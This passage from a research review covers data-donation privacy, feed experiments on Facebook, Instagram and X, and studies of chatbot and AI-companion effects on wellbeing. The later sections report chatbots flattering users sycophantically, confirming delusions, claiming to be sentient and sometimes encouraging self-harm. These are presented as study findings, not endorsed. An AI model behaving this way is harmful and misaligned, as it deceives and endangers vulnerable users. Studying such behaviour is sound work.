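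A filtered history can still reveal personal details about its donor. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed messages in which 1,057 donors described themselves, then had a language model guess details about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. It relied partly on stereotypes and misidentified half of the women as men. Wrong guesses can also harm people, since an advertiser or employer might act on them.

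### Linking one person's records

Users can donate their records from several platforms, so researchers don't have to request them from each platform. In Zaman and Garimella's study, 212 Indian participants donated their Google searches, YouTube histories and ChatGPT conversations. Researchers can link such records by giving each participant a random code and attaching it to all of that person's files and survey answers. Names and payment details belong in a separate file that the analysts cannot open.

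The code hides a person's name, but the joined record reveals more than any of its parts. A clinic's address in a browsing log, a question to a chatbot and phone use on and off through the night might together identify a person and her illness. Even logs of app openings alone carry some risk. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) analysed such logs from more than 1,900 people. Ethics boards had approved the original studies on the assumption that this data posed minimal privacy risk, and the paper raises concerns about that assumption.

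The Observatory therefore removes identifying details where it can and also controls access. Approved researchers work on its servers and may take away only results that describe at least 30 people. They must also explain how overlapping groups relate. If someone published the total chatbot minutes for 31 people and then for 30 of them, readers could subtract to find the remaining person's minutes.

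Researchers also have to decide how long to keep the link between a participant's code and name. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the team stored email addresses apart from the donated ChatGPT histories, scrambled the addresses after paying participants, and kept no link between the two. Anyone who stole the histories would therefore have no list of names to match them to. But the team could not add a later survey to anyone's record, and it had to warn participants that it could not find and delete their data if they changed their minds.

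## Measuring the effects of social media feeds by experiment

Researchers measure how a feed affects people by changing it for a random group and leaving it alone for the rest, because records of what people saw cannot show those effects. They can change the feed with the company's help, or pay people to use a setting the platform already offers, such as a chronological feed. They can also rewrite the feed in the participant's browser before it reaches the screen.

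### The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments run with a company's help took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and picked 15 others, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta invited users through their feeds, and nearly 200,000 took part, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Meta stresses in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it did not pay the academics and that they had full independence. Tech Policy Press notes that Meta was nevertheless closely involved in shaping the questions and methods.

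In the best-known experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months while a control group kept the algorithmically ranked one. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. Neither their political attitudes nor their polarization detectably changed.

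Other experiments in the project each changed one part of the feed. Removing reshared posts did not reduce polarization, but it left people knowing less about politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion in their title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of some of their 62,831 participants for six weeks. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

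*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent result. In an experiment with nearly 16,000 users, Meta changed the feeds of half for three months, removing posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. This cut exposure to those sources by about 70% but did not change any of the ten outcomes on either platform, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

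The experiment was a careful test of a small change. On Facebook, Meta removed about three of the 250 posts that a participant saw each day, so a shift in the average person's beliefs would be surprising. The people most likely to be affected are the 2.5% of users who got about 60% of their political and social content from the pages and groups of untrustworthy sources. If the sample resembled Facebook's users as a whole, it contained at most about 400 of these users, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The study also missed false posts from sources that fact-checkers had caught fewer than two times.

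### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In September 2024 *Science* published a letter about the chronological-feed experiment, an experiment it had published the year before. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election. These "break-glass" measures were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible, so the control group's feed changed partway through the experiment. Guess and colleagues had not reported this. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. That period covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

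The public still does not know what most of the measures did. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes a leaked congressional memo he co-wrote that covers 12 of them. One pushed down posts that matched keywords about voter fraud. Facebook switched it off on 30 November and switched it back on after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Facebook dropped several others in December, while the experiment was still running, so the control group's feed probably changed more than once.

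Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues replied that their comparison was with the algorithm in use at the time and that their conclusions stood. They conceded that the results "might have been different" under another algorithm, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S. The editor decided the paper needed no correction but wrote an editorial to inform readers of the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

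The criticism weakens the finding about exposure but probably does not reverse it. Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them that share would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, which is still 22% smaller. This check is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

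The null result on attitudes still holds for the feed that Facebook ran that autumn, because users were randomly assigned to their feeds. It is weaker evidence about Facebook's normal feed. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, went much further when he said the research showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs". The experiment tested only what happens when people used to a ranked feed go without it for three months.

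### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching feeds in both directions, without X's help. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they were using. Participants were then randomly assigned to one of the feeds for about seven weeks that summer. They earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for the final survey, and 4,965 returned.

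| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 |
| Chronological | Ranked | 580 |
| Ranked | Ranked | 1,918 |
| Ranked | Chronological | 1,841 |

This makes two experiments. The first two rows show the effect of switching the algorithm on, and the last two show the effect of switching it off. The "on" experiment is much smaller, with 1,206 people, because three-quarters of participants were already using the ranked feed, X's default.

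The effects below are in standard deviations (SD). For political attitudes, a positive number means a shift towards conservative positions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
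| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14* | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. It also did not make people more Republican or Democratic. The algorithm did change what people thought about particular issues. For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

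The P value for the "off" result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, so switching off did not undo anything close to 0.12 SD. The difference between the two effects, which is a more reliable guide than whether each is significant, is about 2.9 standard errors, too large to put down to chance.

Most participants kept to their assigned feed. Among those who ran a browser extension that could read the setting, 89.15% were on the assigned feed. In the full sample, 85.38% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. The extension figure may slightly overstate compliance, since people who agree to install research software are probably more diligent than average.

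### Why switching off can miss a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose the ranked feed shows a man a post by a conservative activist he has never heard of, and he follows her. If he later switches to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts, because that feed shows the accounts he follows. In an "off" experiment, both groups have already accumulated such accounts, often over years, and keep following them. Comparing the groups therefore doesn't measure any lasting effect those accounts have. The Facebook and Instagram experiment could have missed such an effect for the same reason.

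Other evidence supports this explanation. The extension saved the first 100 posts that each user would see under each setting. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off did not unfollow the accounts they already followed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had used the chronological feed throughout.

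The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. Only 556 people in the "on" experiment let the researchers see whom they followed. The researchers did not randomly assign people to follow activists, so the new accounts may have accompanied the change in opinion without causing it. Researchers could test the explanation directly by switching the algorithm on for a few weeks, then off, and seeing whether opinions drifted back.

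People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently. They were slightly older than the others, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality traits such as a desire for control. The ranked feed is also the default, so many of these users had probably tried it before, and a first encounter might have had a larger effect.

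It is also unclear whether X favoured posts because they were conservative. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which happened to be conservative content in that place and year. In another country, the same design might push opinion the other way.

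These results look inconsistent with those of Wang and colleagues, who found later in 2023 that X's ranked feed contained news from less extreme sources. This may be because they examined links to news sites, while much of what X added came from activists. Their participants also used both feeds in turn, so anyone who started on the ranked feed and followed new accounts still followed them during the chronological week, which would make the two feeds look more alike.

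### Rewriting the feed in the browser

Changing a setting alters the whole feed, so researchers can't tell from it which posts cause an effect. They can isolate one kind of post by reranking the feed themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer of 2024, as described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the study in 2025. They targeted posts that express hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties.

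The extensions described earlier read a page after the browser has built it. This one steps in sooner, while the posts are still raw data on their way from X:

1. The participant opens the ranked feed, and the browser asks X for a batch of about 35 posts. The extension has replaced the browser's own function for such requests, so X's answer reaches the extension first.
2. The extension holds the answer and sends it to the researchers' server. X's loading circle keeps turning.
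3. The server extracts the text of each post, including any post it quotes and the preview of any article it links to.
4. A small, fast language model picks out the political posts.
5. A larger one, GPT-3.5, checks each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. A post that expresses at least four of them counts as a target.
6. The server moves the target posts down the feed, further for those with higher scores. It stores them and puts them back if the participant scrolls far enough.
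7. The browser receives the new order and displays it as though it had come from X.

The first batch of posts took about three seconds longer to load than usual, and X fetches later batches in the background while people scroll. The control group's posts went through the same steps, with the same delay, but stayed in their original order. In their practical guide, Piccardi and colleagues report that only 1.9% of participants mentioned the delay.

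A second experiment added hostile posts instead. This is harder because outsiders cannot see all the posts that X might have shown someone. The researchers took posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party within the previous 24 hours and inserted them at random positions.

In all, 1,256 people finished the ten-day study, which began with a three-day baseline without changes. The day after the study ended, they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

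| Experiment | People | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. The comparison makes two degrees sound large, but nobody knows whether the shift lasts, so it does not mean that a week of reranking reverses three years of rising polarization.

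Each interval only just excludes zero. The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting a shift of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but the width of the intervals implies that the chance was little more than half. The true effects are therefore probably somewhat smaller than the estimates. Still, two separate groups moved in opposite directions, both as predicted, which would seldom happen by chance. In short surveys inside the feed, the shifts were of similar size or larger, and people reported feeling about 5 points less angry when they saw fewer hostile posts and 5 points angrier when they saw more. By the final survey, the differences in emotion were no longer significant.

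Oddly, adding 23% more hostile posts had about the same effect as removing 91% of them. This may be because the inserted posts came from the 100 with the highest scores, so they were worse than what people usually saw. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ.

The result is consistent with the finding that X's algorithm left affective polarization unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed that X served in 2023, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one potent kind of content, among people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The second experiment shows that ranking can affect hostility between parties, but not how much X's own ranking does.

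### What each design can conclude

| | With the company's help | Through a user setting | In the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers can change | Whatever the company agrees to | Only what the setting changes, all at once | The order and content of posts the platform has sent, plus posts from other sources |
| Question it answers best | What does one ingredient do, across many users? | What does the whole algorithm do, as the company runs it? | What would a different ranking do? |
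| Does it reach phones? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Main weakness | The company decides whether the study happens and knows things the academics do not | Researchers cannot tell which part of the algorithm matters | The platform may react to the changed behaviour |

The last weakness is that X adjusts its recommendations to users' behavior. If the extension hides hostile posts, the participant stops clicking on them, and X may then recommend fewer. The measured effect therefore combines the effects of the researchers' reranking and X's response to it.

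Changes to the algorithm can distort a study even when it is independent of the company. Meta knew about its own emergency measures, but an outside team might never learn of similar ones at X. Bagchi and colleagues observe that academics preregister their experiments, while platforms do not register even major changes to their algorithms. A company that knew a study's dates could improve its feed while the study ran, though Bagchi and colleagues have no evidence that Meta made its changes for that reason.

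All three designs also miss any effect of feeds on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what gets attention, which gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. Switching the feeds of 580 people does not change what activists write, and the control group sees posts from the same supply. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once and compare them with other communities, which a platform could do but an extension cannot.

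### Phones, short studies and old data

Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through a desktop browser. On one recruitment site, 4,293 people started the screening, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the others had unsupported devices or browsers. Anyone who also checked X on a phone saw the normal feed there, which would dilute the effect. Researchers could build a phone app that displays X's mobile site and reranks the feed with much the same code as the extension. Android users can install such an app from outside the official store, but Apple may refuse to distribute it.

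None of the experiments in this section changed a feed for longer than three months. If people gradually follow more of the accounts that the algorithm recommends, a seven-week experiment may understate the effect of years of use. The effect could equally fade as the novelty wears off. Neither X study followed up with participants months later.

The data are ageing too. The X experiment ended in September 2023, ten months before Elon Musk, the platform's owner, endorsed Trump. X has since rewritten its ranking code and brought in Grok, so 0.12 SD is an estimate for a system that no longer exists. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study, which found that X promotes posts at odds with users' values, especially for left-leaning users. That study concerns exposure, so it cannot be used to update the estimate of the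 effect on opinions. Even the 2026 paper on untrustworthy sources analyses an experiment from 2020, which Meta can no longer repeat in the United States because it ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

Allen and Tucker (2025) point out in *Platform-independent experiments on social media* that platform changes can invalidate earlier findings, which is a reason to prefer designs that outsiders can repeat. The setting design is the cheapest of these. Gauthier and colleagues paid each participant at most $10, so payments to the 6,043 people who began came to at most about $60,000, plus YouGov's fees, and a regulator could afford to repeat the study every year.

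### The ethics of changing someone's feed

In 2014 Facebook published an experiment in which it had altered the emotional tone of about 689,000 people's feeds without asking them, and many researchers objected. Participants in the later studies all gave consent, but consent to a feed experiment is never fully informed, because explaining exactly which posts will move could bias people's answers. Piccardi and colleagues therefore gave only essential information beforehand. Their guide recommends explaining the purpose and any deception afterwards.

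Adding hostile posts is harder to justify than removing them, because the researchers expected the added posts to make people feel worse, and they did, in the months before a presidential election. Piccardi and colleagues argue that they created no extra risk, since the posts were already on X and platforms rerank feeds all the time. But a company's practice of doing this without asking users is a weak reason for a university to do it. The researchers' better defence is that they added few posts, a median of about five a day for one week, and that an ethics board had approved the experiment.

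Gauthier and colleagues' design can have lasting effects on participants, although it seems the safest because it changed only what users could change themselves. People who switched on the algorithm for the study became more likely to follow conservative activists, and switching back does not remove those accounts. Researchers who repeat the experiment could record whom participants follow at the start, and at the end give each person a list of the accounts they added.

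## Auditing the effects of chatbots and AI companions

A feed experiment can move the same hostile post up for one group and down for another because the post exists before anyone sees it, but a chatbot writes each reply to fit what the user has just typed. If the woman who asked about magnesium goes on to explain why she sleeps badly, the next reply depends on whether she writes about traffic noise or a divorce. By the tenth message, she has had a conversation that nobody else has had and that only she and the company can read.

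This makes it hard to separate the effects of exposure from the traits users already had. If people who have gloomy conversations with a chatbot are gloomier than others, they may have been gloomier to begin with and written gloomier messages. An auditor can repeat an opening prompt a thousand times, but she has to invent the user's later messages. Memory makes auditing harder still, because a chatbot that draws on two years of earlier chats may answer a question differently than it would for an auditor's new account.

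### Accounts of harm

The weakest evidence about cause comes from people who say that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 such accounts, which a support group called the Human Line Project collected through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and friends wrote the other 90. Two clinicians coded each account for features such as delusions (fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift), and a third rater settled disagreements.

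The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the beliefs. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Before the third rater stepped in, the clinicians agreed on whether delusions were present in 70.8% of accounts. Cohen's kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This moderate agreement is about what one would expect from short accounts written months later.

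Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the accounts cannot show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. The form's questions also influenced the answers. The version for relatives asked directly whether the person had called the AI conscious or alive and whether they had withdrawn from other people. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme, and isolation was among the most common outcomes.

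In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily, and ChatGPT gained memory across chats. But ChatGPT was also gaining users, and a form that opens in August will attract people whose troubles are recent. Morrin and colleagues treat their results as an early warning, much as drug regulators treat reports of side effects.

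### What 19 people's logs contain

Chat logs at least record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the same people may appear in both studies.

The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot implying that it is sentient. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the most sensitive codes required a 9. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It was less reliable on violence, where two researchers confirmed only 82 of the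 133 messages it had flagged as violent thoughts.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, a third and 17%. The 17% figure is probably an error, because it matches the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence.

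The transcripts are alarming, but Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they were bound to find delusions in the logs they kept. They also had no logs from ordinary users for comparison. The chatbot summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of its messages. The study's coding scheme counts this as sycophancy, but the chatbot may do it just as often with someone planning a holiday. Romantic talk may prolong conversations, or people who already intend to talk for a long time may be more inclined to romance.

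### How companions reply to vulnerable users

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations whether or not anyone had come to harm. It used two sets of transcripts. Users donated the first set from two apps: Replika, which gives each user a companion, and Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. After dropping role-play and very short chats, the researchers kept 47 Replika and 98 Character.AI conversations out of 553. The second set contains 386 conversations from an experiment in which 110 people chatted weekly for four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which remembered their earlier sessions.

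From these they estimated each chatbot's "response policy", the probability of each kind of reply given what the user has just expressed:

1. A language model sorts every user message into one of five states: distress about outside events, inner distress, a request for help, a statement of belief, or none of these.
2. It sorts every reply into one of seven kinds, such as advice, a follow-up question, emotional validation or agreement with a belief. One kind covers pushback, setting boundaries and referral to outside help.
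3. The researchers count which state tends to follow each combination of state and reply.
4. An algorithm works backwards from the replies to a set of scores that would explain them, as if the chatbot were choosing whatever scored best over the conversation. This is called inverse reinforcement learning.
5. The scores yield a probability for each kind of reply in each state.

Simple counting would have given nearly the same overall answer. For example, if a chatbot asks a question after 40 of 100 distressed messages, the probability is about 0.4. The more elaborate method helps mainly when a state is rare and counts are unreliable.

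When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 offered advice or practical help more often than the companions did, by 25 percentage points over Character.AI and 30 over Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the transcripts mix 112 different characters. When users asked for help, all three mostly gave it, and the differences were not significant.

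GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its probability of asking a follow-up question about inner distress fell by about 8 points a week, while boundary-setting and referrals became more common. Chu and colleagues see this as gradual disengagement, but a chatbot with a memory might also ask fewer questions because it already has the answers from earlier weeks. The study did not measure whether these changes helped or harmed users.

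The comparison between products is weak because their users and settings also differed. Replika's users chose which chats to donate, whereas GPT-4.1's users took part in an experiment. The labelling model also missed about two-thirds of the replies that human raters classed as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so all three chatbots probably do these things more often than the results suggest.

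### Trials that compare chatbots

Only random assignment can deal with the problem that people who choose to confide in a chatbot may differ from those who don't. The best-known trial, by Fang and colleagues, lasted a month and gave every participant a chatbot. The MIT Media Lab ran it with OpenAI, which made the product being tested and employed four of the eleven authors. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), states that the two institutions obtained ethics approval jointly.

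The 981 participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.32 minutes, so their exposure was small.

The first version of the paper reported that people using voice ended up slightly less lonely than those using text. That estimate compared people with equal daily use, but voice itself increased daily use, from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. Controlling for something the treatment changes can undo the benefit of random assignment. A revised version reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

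Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, but this is weaker evidence because participants chose how long to talk. Adjusting for their loneliness at the start helps, but someone whose month went badly may have talked more as a result.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied a chatbot's warmth directly. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama to make its behaviour towards users more or less relationship-seeking. They did not need Meta's agreement, because Meta lets anyone download the model. No author worked at Meta. One had a post at Mercor, an AI company, and the others were at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and a non-profit group. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

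People who had the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. But warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. They call this figure the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine. "Harm" is a strong word for two trends in a person's ratings, and the estimate relies on a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach significance.

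Sycophantic AI may affect how people feel about their social lives. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), researchers at Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute split 1,364 participants into four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth had no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI rated their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. The researchers had listed the social-life rating in advance as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people who tried all three styles preferred the sycophantic one.

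### Trials with a group that has no chatbot

Trials that compare chatbot use with a control condition disagree, partly because the control conditions differ. The French trial found that people who had daily personal conversations with a chatbot became lonelier than those who carried on as usual. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over 21 days and found no significant effect on loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who had a wellbeing app called Flourish for six weeks gained a stronger sense of belonging than a control group. An app designed to improve wellbeing may well do more good than a general chatbot, so this result does not contradict the others.

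In a study of 296 students reported by UBC News, texting a stranger reduced loneliness but talking to a chatbot did not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have given the human partners an advantage.

In the most useful recent trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). The team came from three universities and needed no help from OpenAI. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked the list of recent conversations in each ChatGPT account, so it could also detect ChatGPT use on phones, but it would have missed Gemini use on phones.

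The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

Uneven dropout can bias the comparison between the two groups. Of the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, probably because the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one $5.71. The researchers' statistical adjustments for dropout gave similar results, but such adjustments can only use what the team measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the study excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the most dependent users.

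Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the estimated difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, larger than during the break. New habits might explain this, since the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference in use. Dropout or chance could also explain it, so the trial needs repeating.

### Why trials miss rare harms

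None of these trials could have settled whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). With the 2,028 people in Kirk's trial, the chance is 18%.

To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, researchers need enough users that a clean result would be surprising if the rate were real. They find the number by solving:

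0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 30,000

All 30,000 must get through the trial unharmed. Even then, 30,000 is enough only if the harm never occurs without a chatbot, but some people become psychotic or suicidal whatever software they use. If one person in 10,000 would have a crisis during the trial anyway and the chatbot doubles the risk, the trial needs about 235,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

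Even a small risk matters when so many people use the product. Morrin and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. A harm that affected one in 10,000 of them would affect 90,000 people.

### What companies have published from their logs

Only the companies have records of enough people to study harms this rare. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates from its own records. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.35 million for each of the other two categories. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* also quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages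 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Small errors in detection could change these figures greatly. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who had no symptoms, the false alarms alone would amount to about 0.1% of users, more than the 0.07% figure. More than a third of Moore and colleagues' own flags for violence were wrong, and they recommend "healthy uncertainty" about proportions from automated labels.

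A weekly share also does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week. OpenAI could calculate the yearly share by following accounts over time, but outsiders cannot.

Above all, the figures count signs of distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. They do not compare users with similar people who do not use ChatGPT, or with the same users before they started. A user who tells ChatGPT about suicidal plans may have had them for years, and the conversation may have helped.

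OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. This figure rates replies by OpenAI's own standard and doesn't show how many users fared better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds results from deliberately difficult tests and states that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

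Other company analyses describe what people use chatbots for. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional support, advice or companionship. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Neither figure measures effects on users, and a small share of a very large number of conversations can still involve many vulnerable people.

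### Do chatbots cause the harm, or attract people at risk?

Those who doubt that chatbots cause serious harm argue that distress among users doesn't show that chatbots caused it, since distressed people may seek out chatbots just as suicidal people call a crisis line. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. In Morrin's study, 52 of the 95 users who reported harm to themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems who turn to chatbots, notes that such people often struggle to get timely support elsewhere.

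The opposing argument is that a chatbot, unlike a phone line, itself replies to its user. A friend might question a grand theory about faster-than-light travel, but a sycophantic chatbot will praise it at any hour, for as long as the user likes. A user's prior diagnosis doesn't refute this argument, because a product can do the most damage to people who were already at risk.

Surveys that follow people over time suggest that using chatbots socially may make people lonelier, and that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more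 chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Earlier use was not directly linked to later wellbeing, but people who were using companions heavily at the second survey saw less of other people and had lower wellbeing. Because the researchers measured use, social contact and wellbeing in that same survey, they cannot tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people without friends turned to chatbots.

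Better evidence would come from situations in which the two explanations predict different results:

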